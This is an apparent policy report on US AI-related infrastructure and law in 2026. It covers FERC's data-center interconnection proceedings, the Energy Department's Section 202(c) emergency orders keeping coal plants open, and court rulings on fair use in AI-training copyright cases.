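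FERC thought an ordinary rulemaking would be too inefficient, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026). Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026) reports more than 3,500 pages of public comments in the docket, and FERC would have had to answer the important comments. Its last major rule on connecting power plants took 13 months from proposal to final text, and grid operators then had to write their own plans to comply.

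FERC also had a working example in SPP that a uniform rule might have disrupted. In January 2026 it had approved a special study process for large loads there, with a nonrefundable $10,000 application fee and a $100,000 deposit to discourage speculation. In June it approved an SPP service that lets these customers use whatever capacity is available for up to seven years while they wait for firm service.

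Steptoe's *Accelerating Grid Access for Large Loads* identifies five issues in the six orders:

1. faster applications and studies for large loads
2. clearer information about the cost of upgrades, and protection for other customers
3. suitable transmission services for data centers beside power plants
4. suitable services for customers that can cut their usage
5. quicker connection of power plants built to serve a large load nearby

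FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, skips most of the third issue because the co-location case was already dealing with it. The commission suggests defining a large load as a single site with peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, connected at more than 69 kilovolts, and allowing no more than 60 to 90 days for a study. It also suggests that PJM consider whether cheaper equipment could free up room on existing lines before anyone builds new ones, and that PJM be able to disconnect a large load remotely in an emergency.

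FERC claimed much less jurisdiction than Wright had proposed. It asserted exclusive authority over how transmission providers study the service a large load needs, and over the resulting transmission rates. States would still decide who may sell power to a data center, on what retail terms, and where the developer may build it. FERC said it "need not comprehensively address" its jurisdiction over the rest.

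National security had little to do with FERC's legal reasoning. The commission mentioned that commenters had raised it, and cited Trump's AI Action Plan in a footnote about equipment that operators can install quickly. But the Federal Power Act requires FERC to judge whether rates are just, reasonable and free of undue discrimination. Wright could make the issue urgent for FERC, but he could not change that test, which applies to an AI campus in the same way as to an aluminum smelter.

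### Why August became November

The grid operators had 60 days, until August 17, to respond. FERC also offered to pause a proceeding for up to 90 days if an operator asked by August 3 and explained what changes it was preparing. The National Law Review calculated that a full pause would end on November 16. The operators filed on that date, so the new deadline matches an extension that FERC's June orders already allowed.

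During those months FERC also ruled on a separate PJM plan. PJM wanted large loads to bring their own new generating capacity or accept an interim service under which it could cut their power first in a shortage. On October 9, FERC rejected both options and accepted only the definition of a large load and a registry of them, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*. The commission said the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

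The decision shows that state authority can help data centers as well as obstruct them. PJM wanted to restrict new data centers until power plants caught up, and FERC refused partly because the restriction would encroach on state authority. In March, FERC had also denied a complaint by PJM's independent market monitor, which wanted it to establish that PJM may refuse large loads. RTO Insider quotes supporters of the complaint as writing that PJM "can and must say 'no'" until it has enough supply. For now, a state can impose such a condition on a retail customer with less legal risk than PJM can.

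*Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) reports sweeping proposals from five of the grid operators. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM proposed the most thorough change to the study process, while others focused on flexible customers, rules for bringing new capacity, and cost information.

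PJM's Fast Energization plan would study new power plants and large loads together and cut the expected time for the interconnection process from two years to one, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). An early screening round would give developers a rough answer, and those who wanted to continue would have to commit money sooner. Studying plants and loads together can avoid unnecessary grid upgrades. A new plant next to a new data center may need few upgrades because much of its power travels only a short distance, but studying them separately could lead to expensive upgrades for each.

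PJM asked FERC for a 60-day comment period, ending in mid-January 2027, and a decision within 120 days, by mid-March. FERC must first decide whether to accept a one-year study after suggesting 60 to 90 days. PJM can answer that its study also covers the power plants, without which a data center might be connected but lack a reliable supply, though a developer with a finished building would probably still prefer the shorter study.

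FERC also has to decide whether PJM's new services and cost information resolve the problems it identified in June. If they don't, it can make its preliminary finding final and write the replacement itself. Commissioner David LaCerte says FERC will dictate solutions if the operators don't provide them, which he describes as a duty, not a threat (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). FERC also has to rule on the other operators' proposals and could still return to a national rule.

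### What the administration got

Wright got FERC's attention and a more active policy, but not the national rule or the broad jurisdiction he had proposed.

| Wright's proposal | FERC's response by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Standard national procedures | Separate proceedings for six grid operators |
| Federal jurisdiction over connecting large loads to transmission | Claimed authority over studies and transmission rates; left the rest undecided |
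| Threshold of 20 megawatts | Suggested 50 megawatts for PJM |
| Faster studies for flexible customers, perhaps in 60 days | Suggested 60 to 90 days for large loads generally; PJM proposed one year |
| Large loads pay the full cost of their upgrades | Suggested a guaranteed minimum payment |
| Final action by April 30, 2026 | Preliminary findings on June 18; PJM has asked for a decision by mid-March 2027 |

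This is a better result for the administration than Perry got in 2018. FERC accepted Wright's account of the problem and adopted many of his practical ideas, including faster studies and services for flexible customers. It resisted mainly on the legal question of jurisdiction. A court might have struck down a broad claim of jurisdiction, and the whole rule with it, so the narrower course is legally safer. But it gives developers no new federal right to connect in a state where connecting is difficult.

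The administration wanted to protect other electricity customers as well as move quickly. In January 2026 the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states called on PJM to buy new generating capacity and charge the cost to suppliers of data centers that had neither brought their own capacity nor agreed to be cut off in a shortage. In a rare filing at FERC in October, the Energy Department urged PJM to track whether each project was delayed, reduced or canceled, so that the costs of new power plants could fall on the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). So even a government that wants to build data centers quickly may keep some of the rules that protect other customers.

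### Generators, transformers and lines

FERC can shorten a study much more easily than it can increase the supply of electricity. PJM expects peak demand to grow by about 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centers. To make sure it will have enough power, it holds auctions that pay plants to be available in a future year. The auction for the year beginning in June 2027 fell 6.6 gigawatts short of the amount PJM wanted, according to FERC (2026). The next one fell about 6.8 gigawatts short, and PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) attributes both shortfalls to large loads.

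A shortfall of this kind leaves a thinner margin when plants fail or the weather turns hot, though it doesn't make blackouts certain, because PJM aims to buy more capacity than it expects to use. PJM had to use emergency procedures on October 12–14, 2026, when unusual heat arrived while many plants and lines were out of service for maintenance. Christopher Pilong, who directs PJM's operations planning, told FERC's commissioners that this would not have happened two or three years earlier. Data centers run almost constantly, so they have used up some of the spare capacity that grid operators once had in spring and autumn.

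The queue for new power plants is very slow. PJM plans to finish the agreements for one group of projects in February 2027, although their developers had to apply by September 2021. PJM (2026) lists shortcuts it has since introduced, including an expedited track for up to ten large projects a year and a way for a new plant to take over the grid rights of one that is closing. PJM can still remove projects from the queue over deficient applications, as it did in August 2026 with a 750-megawatt project by the nuclear company Oklo. FERC rejected Oklo's complaint.

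PJM is also trying to buy the missing capacity directly. It had hoped to start in September 2026, but on September 29 FERC suspended the plan for five months and ordered further proceedings on who should pay. PJM filed an amended version a month later and now hopes to begin on March 1, 2027. Even then, the winning bidders will have to build their plants. In the meantime, the energy secretary's emergency orders can keep old plants open.

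Equipment sets another limit. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large power transformer, or about two and a half years. Suppose a utility can order the transformer for a data center only after the study has shown which kind it needs:

two-year study: 24 + 30 = 54 months

PJM's one-year study: 12 + 30 = 42 months

90-day study: 3 + 30 = 33 months

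PJM's proposal would save this customer a year, but even if the study were instant, the customer would still wait 30 months for the transformer. Utilities can shorten that wait by ordering common models in advance, if regulators let them recover the cost. Late equipment also delays power plants, as happened with xAI's permanent plant in Southaven.

Faster studies can also help one developer without increasing the total power supply. If ten data centers need a gigawatt each and the region can supply only three, approving all ten sooner mostly changes which three open first, because it doesn't add the missing seven gigawatts. PJM makes a similar point about its own proposal, saying that neither generation nor transmission is arriving fast enough and that the part its planners can influence is how quickly they study new projects.

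New lines are slow to build too, although utilities can sometimes avoid building them. FERC wants grid operators to consider sensors that show when a line can safely carry more power, and replacement wires with higher capacity. Suppliers told the commission that this equipment can often add capacity within one to three years. A data center may take only one or two years to build, so it could still be finished before the extra capacity is available.

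Interim service is the most promising legal change because it lets customers use equipment that already exists. A grid built for the hottest afternoon has spare capacity in many other hours, so a data center that agrees to stop drawing power when the grid is most strained could connect before the utility finishes its upgrades. PJM is working with data center companies to test whether they can delay some computing jobs. Delays would suit AI training better than services that people expect to respond immediately. Developers would have to decide whether opening earlier is worth leaving chips idle during some hours.

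### Who pays for the upgrades

Ratepayer advocates from five states said FERC's June order to PJM failed to address how PJM allocates the cost of network upgrades, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026). A group of electric cooperatives had told the commission that about 10 gigawatts of growth in Virginia, driven largely by data centers, led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

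FERC had proposed two protections in the order. PJM would publish which upgrades large loads require and what those upgrades cost, so that states could charge data centers for them. The company buying transmission service for a data center would also guarantee a minimum payment, backed by collateral, even if the data center used less power than planned or never opened. Some utilities already have such agreements. According to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026), the collateral often covers ten years of expected costs, but Commissioner Judy Chang warned that individually negotiated deals may not protect other customers well enough.

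In the earlier example, such a guarantee would prevent most of the harm. If the 1,000-megawatt data center never opened, its supplier would still pay about $50.9 million a year, and the rate for everyone else would be about $50,900 per megawatt instead of $56,000, though still above the original $50,000. FERC's proposal protects customers if a data center never opens, but the advocates were also worried about a data center that opens on schedule and pays less than it costs to connect.

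The cost of regional lines is harder to charge to the data centers that need them. PJM divides half the cost of its largest transmission projects among all its zones by their share of demand, and the other half by who uses the line. If a $1 billion project serves data centers in Virginia, a zone elsewhere with 10 percent of PJM's demand pays $50 million of the first half. That zone's state regulators can't make a data center in Virginia pay it instead. FERC said it did not intend to question these regional methods, and its proposal on cost information covers only upgrades that utilities plan locally.

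FERC answered that it regulates wholesale transmission rates, while states decide how to divide the resulting costs among homes and businesses. It also welcomed a pledge by data center developers, which Trump proclaimed in March 2026, to shield other customers from higher prices. FERC's legal point is sound for costs within one state, where regulators can create a separate rate for data centers. But it does not address the complaint about regional lines, because FERC alone approves the method that spreads those costs across state borders. BAAJA makes data centers pay for their own grid connections, but the cost of a line that serves a whole region may be hard to assign to any one data center.

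## Emergency orders that keep power plants open

Energy Secretary Chris Wright can order a power plant to keep running, and he doesn't need the consent of FERC, the plant's owner or the state. Since May 2025 he has used this power, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, to stop seven plants from closing. A federal appeals court ruled in September 2026 that the first of these orders was unlawful, but Wright issued another one for the same plant two months later.

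### What Section 202(c) allows

The section applies during a war, or when the secretary finds that "an emergency exists" because of a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel, water or power facilities, or "other causes". He may then order temporary connections and tell plants to generate power. The Energy Department's 1981 regulations define an emergency as an unexpected shortage and leave long-term problems to the utilities, according to *The President and the Power Grid* (2026), an essay in the Michigan Law Review.

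The section's 90-day limit covers only orders that may conflict with environmental law, as orders to burn coal often do. The secretary can renew such an order for up to 90 days at a time, and Congress set no maximum number of renewals. An owner that breaks a pollution rule by obeying the order is not liable, even in a citizen suit. The secretary must limit generation to the hours the emergency requires and follow environmental rules as far as practicable. Earthjustice's *Request for Rehearing and Stay of DOE Order No. 202-25-7* argued that the second order for the Campbell coal plant in Michigan lacked the required conditions. In the most recent order for the plant, Wright told the grid operator to run it only during the hours necessary, according to the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026).

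Congress provided no federal money for these orders. If the companies involved can't agree on compensation, regulators set it, and electricity customers usually end up paying.

For most of this power's history, the government used it for storms and blackouts. From 2000 to October 1, 2026, the department used it in response to 39 events, 23 of them weather-related, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. Before the Campbell order, the department had issued orders only when a utility, a state or a grid operator requested them. During Trump's first term, the department considered using the power to save coal and nuclear plants but doubted it had the authority.

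### From Campbell to seven plants

Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, had planned to close the 63-year-old Campbell plant at the end of May 2025. It had bought a gas plant to help replace it and expected the whole plan to save customers $600 million over twenty years. State regulators and MISO, the Midwest's grid operator, had approved the closure. On May 23, Wright ordered the plant to remain available.

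He relied partly on a forecast by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. NERC had rated the region's risk of a summer shortage as "elevated". The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026), by a lawyer who filed a brief against the order, points out that New England and almost all of the Midwest had the same rating. By that reasoning, hardly any plant in either region could close. For summer 2026, NERC lowered MISO's rating to "normal" without counting Campbell's output.

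More orders followed. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists coal plants under orders in Michigan, Washington, Indiana and Colorado, and Wright issued an order for one in Florida in June 2026. The seventh plant, Eddystone in Pennsylvania, burns oil and gas.

| Plant | Approximate capacity under order | Planned closure | Most recent order reported |
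|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell, Michigan | 1,500 MW | May 2025 | November 13, 2026 |
| Eddystone, Pennsylvania | 760 MW | May 2025 | November 20, 2026 |
| Centralia, Washington | 730 MW | End of 2025 | Still under order in September 2026 |
| Schahfer, Indiana | 850 MW | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
| Culley, Indiana | 100 MW | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
| Craig, Colorado | 450 MW | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
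| Stanton, Florida | 465 MW | June 2026 | November 30, 2026 |

These add up to about 4.9 gigawatts, but some of that capacity is largely unavailable. The Craig unit was already broken when Wright told its owner to keep it available. The owner of one Indiana plant said the plant could not run without tens of millions of dollars in repairs.

The government claims a much larger effect. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026) credits Trump with keeping more than 17 gigawatts of coal power online in 2025. The coal plants that Wright put under order that year had about 3.6 gigawatts of capacity, roughly a fifth of that. Owners must have postponed most of the other closures without an order. Rising demand gave them a good commercial reason to wait, and some may have expected an order if they didn't.

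### What Campbell costs

Consumers Energy reported losing $135 million on Campbell, after revenue from power sales, from the first order to the end of 2025. *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (PBS News, 2026) put the cost at $259 million in September 2026, and *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online* (Walton, 2026) put it above $300 million by November. Inside Climate News reports that the company's lawyer told judges in May that the net cost was only $43 million. He may have credited the plant with more revenue.

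The losses in the company's filings come to about $600,000 a day, or $400 per megawatt of capacity. In PJM's auction for the year beginning in June 2027, plants earned about $333 per megawatt-day for being available, the highest price the rules allowed. The comparison is rough because Campbell is in a different market, but it suggests that the government has chosen an expensive way to secure capacity.

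FERC decided in 2025 to spread Campbell's costs across much of MISO's territory, which helps explain why Illinois and Minnesota joined Michigan in suing. Proceedings over who pays were still pending at FERC in September 2026.

### The energy emergency and AI

On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency. In the declaration, he warned of high demand to power "the next generation of technology", which PBS News takes to mean AI and data centers. He left wind and solar out of the definition of energy. The Interior Department responded with emergency procedures that cut a full environmental study to about 28 days for some projects. In February the Senate voted 52 to 47 against ending the emergency.

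A declaration of this kind unlocks powers that Congress has written into other laws, but the power in Section 202(c) isn't one of them. To use it, Wright still has to find that there is an emergency in the supply of electricity. Trump linked the declaration to Section 202(c) in an April 2025 order on grid reliability, which named AI data centers as a cause of rising demand. He told the Energy Department to make its own assessment of the grid and to speed up its Section 202(c) procedures.

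The Department of Energy published its assessment that July. It assumed 50 gigawatts of new data center demand and 104 gigawatts of plant closures by 2030, and predicted that outages could grow from about eight hours a year to more than 800. The department cited the assessment in January 2026 in its *Order No. 202-26-07* to the utility Duke Energy. Its *Order No. 202-26-06*, for PJM, also cites Trump's AI Action Plan.

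AI therefore appears in the orders mostly as background. In the passage quoted in the Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025), Wright based the first Campbell order on a shortage of electricity, a shortage of power plants and "other causes". He did not list a sudden increase in demand, the ground that seems to fit AI best. A sudden increase would have been hard to prove, because utilities and grid operators had been forecasting data center growth for years.

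### Data centers' own generators

Under some orders, data centers are asked to run their backup generators during a shortage, which leaves more grid power for everyone else. Most have diesel generators in case the grid fails. Before a severe winter storm in January 2026, the department estimated that data centers and other large sites had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, about seven times the capacity of the plants it has kept open. It authorized the Texas grid operator to call on such generators as a last resort.

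PJM asked for similar authority on May 17, 2026. In the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), Wright found an emergency in PJM's region, citing a sudden increase in demand among other causes, and directed the owners of backup generators to comply. This order is much closer to the section's traditional use than the Campbell order, because a grid operator asked for help with a specific problem. The power that can help an AI company by keeping a coal plant open can also burden it by making its data centers burn diesel so that their neighbors have electricity. Backup generators could not replace a coal plant for long, since many have limited fuel on site and pollute heavily.

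### The case in court

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order in the federal appeals court in Washington. A unanimous panel of three judges ruled for them on September 11, 2026. The D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) gives three main reasons:

- **The text.** An emergency is a risk of a substantial shortfall that calls for immediate action.
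- **The structure.** The two preceding subsections let states and utilities cooperate voluntarily or ask FERC to order a connection. Congress placed the secretary's emergency power after them, as a last resort.
- **The history.** For almost a century states have decided which power plants to build and which to close.

The secretary can therefore act only when the danger requires the federal government in particular to act. In Michigan, the state, the utility and MISO had spent years planning for the closure. The judges warned that the department's reading of "emergency" "invites frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

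The government had argued that the secretary alone decides how much risk of a shortage is too much. Its best practical argument is that closing a plant is hard to reverse. Once the workers have left and the owner has dismantled the boilers, nobody can restart the plant during a heat wave, so a secretary who waits until a shortage is certain may act too late. This argument is weaker where the utility has already arranged a replacement, as it had at Campbell.

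Officials also say the orders prevented blackouts during the winter and probably saved hundreds of lives. They note that Campbell supplied over 650 megawatts every day from January 21 to February 1, 2026. That proves the plant was useful, but to show that it prevented a blackout, the department would also have to show that other plants could not have supplied the same power. Stanton produced 66,230 megawatt-hours in the week from January 31, about 85 percent of its maximum, but no order was keeping it open then because its planned shutdown was still four months away.

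Opponents also argue that the orders could reduce supply in the long run. An investor who expects the government to keep old plants running has less reason to build a new one, because the old plants will hold down the price of power during shortages. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, and the economists Paul Joskow and Richard Schmalensee filed a brief in a federal suit, calling the order at issue unnecessary and disruptive to electricity markets (Olson, Sercy and Norris, 2026, *Niskanen Center files amicus brief in federal suit over DOE's intervention*).

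### Orders after the ruling

Wright kept issuing orders after he lost. The November 13 order for the Campbell plant was its seventh, and the November 30 order for Florida is number 53 for 2026.

The panel set aside only the first Campbell order, which had expired in August 2025, more than a year before the decision. Wright had issued five more by the time the judges ruled. Opponents who challenge one 90-day order at a time will often win after it has expired, when the plant has already burned the coal and the owner has spent the money.

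The department also asked the full court to rehear the case, a request that normally keeps a judgment from taking formal effect until the court answers. It argued that the act does not require it to "subordinate, delay, or defer" to states or utilities, according to Cedar News' *Energy Department Asks Full Court to Rehear Michigan Coal Case* (2026). A coalition of states led by West Virginia supported the department in November, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*, so some states would accept federal intervention that others are fighting. Other orders are also being challenged, including the Stanton order in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Petition for Review* (2026).

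If the ruling stands, Wright could still use the section where AI demand causes a real shortage. He would have to show that the danger requires immediate action and that the state and its utilities can't or won't respond. A region that approved many data centers and neglected its power supply might meet that test, though Michigan did not.

### How much power this keeps for AI

Under the Berkeley projections used earlier for federal land, American data center capacity grows by 34 to 92 gigawatts between 2023 and 2028. The 4.9 gigawatts under emergency orders equal 5 to 14 percent of that growth, or about 10 percent of the 50 gigawatts the Energy Department assumed for 2030. These percentages are upper limits because some of the units barely run and the power goes to all customers, not just data centers.

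The orders matter more in particular regions. POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* reports that the department cited a survey projecting a capacity deficit in MISO of 1.4 gigawatts in 2027 and 8.2 in 2030. Campbell alone could roughly cover the 2027 deficit, but less than a fifth of the 2030 deficit. Wright said in January 2026 that he planned to stop as many coal closures as possible over the next three years. Even if he stopped them all, total supply would only stay the same while demand grew.

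A utility deciding whether it can serve a new data center for twenty years also can't count on a plant that is running under a 90-day order and may close in February. The department barred MISO from treating Campbell as a regular capacity resource, a restriction that Earthjustice disputed.

### The Defense Production Act

Section 202(c) does not let the secretary build a power plant or a transformer. But the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president pay companies to expand production and require manufacturers to fill defense orders before others. Congress defined national defense in the act broadly enough to include energy production.

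Biden declared transformers and other grid equipment eligible for that money in June 2022, but the Energy Department gave its first awards to heat pump factories. Trump's energy emergency declaration told agencies to recommend uses of the act where they thought it necessary. In May 2025 he told the Energy Department to seek voluntary agreements with nuclear companies under the act to secure their fuel supply.

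Moving a data center's transformer order to the front of the line would help that data center but delay other customers. Suppose a factory makes 100 large transformers a year and the government puts ten data center orders first. Every customer moved back waits about five weeks longer, and the factory still makes 100. Paying for a second factory would increase the supply, but building it and training its workers would take years.

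## Copyright and AI training in the United States

No official can order an author to let a company copy a book, although the energy secretary can order a coal plant to stay open. Private owners hold copyrights and enforce them in civil suits, so a government that wants to protect AI training must persuade judges or get Congress to change the law. The Trump administration has so far tried to persuade judges. In September 2026 the Justice Department told a federal court in New York that training on copyrighted text is fair use, but the judge had not ruled by late November.

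### What OpenAI and Google asked for

The White House collected advice for its AI Action Plan in early 2025. In March, OpenAI and Google each asked it to protect training on copyrighted works, but neither proposed a new US copyright exemption.

OpenAI wanted the government to defend fair use as it stood, mainly because of China. The company argued that Chinese developers would use copyrighted data whatever American judges decided, so if American firms lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". It suggested that officials oppose stricter copyright rules abroad, check how much data American firms can get, and release more of the government's own data. It also wanted officials to follow the lawsuits at home and intervene where important principles were at risk. About 18 months later, the Justice Department intervened in OpenAI's own case.

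Google asked for balanced copyright rules, such as fair use and text-and-data-mining exceptions, and said they spare developers long and unpredictable negotiations with data owners. Text-and-data-mining exceptions are statutory permissions to copy works for computer analysis. Several other countries have them, but the United States has no general one, and Google did not ask Congress to write one.

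Relying on fair use had a tactical advantage over asking Congress for an exemption. A company that asks for one seems to concede that it needs it, and publishers and film studios could then lobby to rewrite the bill. But judges decide what use is fair, and they may rule against the company.

In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (2025), the law professor Matthew Sag wrote that he expects most training to be fair use, but he advised the White House to be ready to act if courts disagreed. He predicted that companies could respond to a loss in court by training in Singapore, Israel or Japan and serving American customers from there, because a trained model is mostly not a copy of its training data. Moving would be slow for a frontier developer, which would need enough chips and electricity in the new country. The European Union has tried to discourage such moves by extending its copyright rules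 to models trained abroad.

### Disagreement inside the government

On May 9, 2025, the US Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress, released a draft report on AI training. It concluded that only some training is fair use. Noncommercial research would probably qualify, it said, but a company that copied vast numbers of works to generate competing material probably would not, especially if it took them from illegal sources. The office thought legislation was premature and preferred to let the licensing market develop.

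The next day Trump dismissed the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, who sued to keep her job. The report was only advice, so dismissing her didn't change the law, and judges could still find its reasoning convincing.

Trump said in July that an AI program could not succeed if it had to pay for every article or book. The Action Plan, released the same day, did not mention copyright. The White House set out a fuller position in March 2026, which the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) summarizes. The White House said that training on copyrighted material does not in itself violate copyright law. It also encouraged Congress to consider letting copyright owners license their works collectively, as songwriters do, but said the law should not decide when a developer needs a license. That left the main question to the courts.

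### The four factors in three cases

Three trial judges had ruled by the summer of 2025 on whether training AI on copyrighted material is fair use. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a start-up used material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to train a rival search engine. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued over the use of their books to train chatbots.

| Factor | *Ross* | *Bartz*, on training | *Kadrey* |
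|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Against fair use: Ross was building a competitor to Westlaw | For: the model learns from books to write new text | For: the model has a different purpose from the books |
| Nature of the work | For: the material was only slightly creative | Against: the books are expressive | Against: the books are expressive |
| Amount used | For: Ross's users never saw the copied text | For: the model needed whole books and did not pass them on | For: copying whole books was reasonable for the purpose |
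| Effect on the market | Against: Ross could replace Westlaw and harm a market for training data | For: no copies reached the public | For: the authors offered too little evidence of harm |
| Result | Not fair use | Fair use | Fair use on this evidence |

The first and fourth factors usually matter most. In *Ross*, they outweighed the other two, according to the law firm Klehr Harrison.

Ross's search engine answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, which anyone may copy. To train it, Ross used about 25,000 memos in which a contractor had paired questions with good and bad answers. The contractor based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in an opinion. The trial judge found that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes. He ruled that this was not fair use because Ross had used Westlaw's material to build a legal research tool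 that would compete with Westlaw.

Judges call a use "transformative" if it has a new purpose or character instead of replacing the original. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup found that training a chatbot easily met this test. He compared the model to a reader who wants to become a writer. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed in *Kadrey* that the use was highly transformative, but he thought an author could still win by proving harm to the market.

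### Which losses count

Copyright owners claim three kinds of market harm. A chatbot may reproduce their text, so people read it there instead of buying it. Owners may lose the license fees that developers would have paid to train on their work. AI-generated works may also take sales from the originals without copying them, a theory called *market dilution*.

Everyone accepts that the first counts, though the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* could not get Meta's model to produce more than about 50 words from their books. Judges disagree about the second. The trial judge in *Ross* counted the possible market for training data, but Alsup and Chhabria did not. The argument for counting it is circular, because an owner can always claim to have lost the fee for the disputed use but is entitled to that fee only if the use is not fair.

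The dilution theory would change the outcome of many cases. Suppose a biography sells 10,000 copies a year until chatbot users generate hundreds of rival biographies, none of which copies a sentence from it, and sales fall to 6,000. None of the 4,000 lost sales count under the usual test, because the rivals contain nothing that belongs to the author, but they all count under the dilution theory if the developer trained the model on the biography, and perhaps on books like it.

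Chhabria thought such harm could often defeat fair use, since a model can flood a market in a way no human imitator can. But the authors suing Meta had barely argued the point, so Meta won. Alsup rejected the theory, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to competing books.

Authors Alliance, a group that favors broad fair use, told the New York court that a dilution rule would extend beyond AI, according to Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. A scholar who copies thousands of novels to study a genre, then writes a popular novel in it, might have to pay. Defenders of the rule can answer that fair use already depends on the facts of each case, and that a single novelist doesn't flood a market.

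### The price of pirated books

Anthropic won on training in *Bartz* but had to pay $1.5 billion because it had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. Judge Alsup held that keeping those copies in a permanent library was not fair use. He ruled for the company on the print books that it bought, cut apart and scanned.

Copyright law lets an owner who registered in time claim statutory damages without proving a loss. They range from $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The settlement covered about 482,000 books:

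minimum damages: 482,000 × $750 = about $360 million

settlement: 482,000 × about $3,100 = $1.5 billion

maximum damages: 482,000 × $150,000 = about $72 billion

Anthropic therefore paid about four times the minimum to avoid the risk of a far larger award. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the settlement's approval to July 2026. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models. The settlement gave it no license for future training.

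Anthropic's settlement was large for a copyright case but less than 1 percent of the $183 billion at which investors valued the company at the time, and the case did not delay its models. Ross, a small developer, closed in early 2021, four years before any judge ruled on fair use, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

### The Third Circuit rules against Ross

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, upheld the ruling against Ross. It was the first American appeals court to decide whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

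In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that Westlaw's headnotes are original enough for copyright and that Ross used them for a highly similar purpose, hoping to compete directly. Ross had advertised its product against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. The judge also noted that Ross's system generated no new text.

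Both sides of the wider dispute have reasons to cite the case. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, gave its view in the title of an article by Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Mills goes further and reads the decision as barring fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. If other courts adopted that rule, every licensing deal OpenAI signs would weaken its defense. But the holding stated at the start of the court's opinion is much narrower and rests on direct competition. A developer can argue that a chatbot that drafts emails and computer code is not a substitute for a novel, though that argument is harder to make for a chatbot that summarizes the day's news.

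Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects to the other half of the decision. When there are only a few ways to state an idea, copyright normally doesn't protect the wording, because protecting it would let the first person to use it own the idea. The group thinks the court misapplied this principle to headnotes, which often follow a judge's words closely.

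Ross asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The company also says it plans to go to the Supreme Court, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026). The OpenAI case is in New York, which is in a different circuit, so the decision does not bind the judge there, though he may find it persuasive.

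### The Justice Department takes OpenAI's side

Judge Sidney Stein is handling about a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those by *The New York Times* and the Authors Guild. On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department filed a 19-page statement of interest in all of them, asking Stein to reject any argument that training language models on copyrighted text violates copyright.

**National security.** The department begins with the president's policy of American dominance in AI. It cites a 2022 warning from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, that failing to adopt AI could harm national security. The military and intelligence agencies use AI to analyze information, improve weapons and recommend targets. The department therefore argues that legal rules that make AI much harder to develop threaten security and help adversaries that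 have no such rules.

This shows that AI matters to the military, but not that license fees would keep the military from getting it. In a footnote, the department takes no position on whether licensing is feasible or would threaten the industry's existence. It claims only that mandatory licensing would hamper innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage, and it doesn't estimate the cost or delay.

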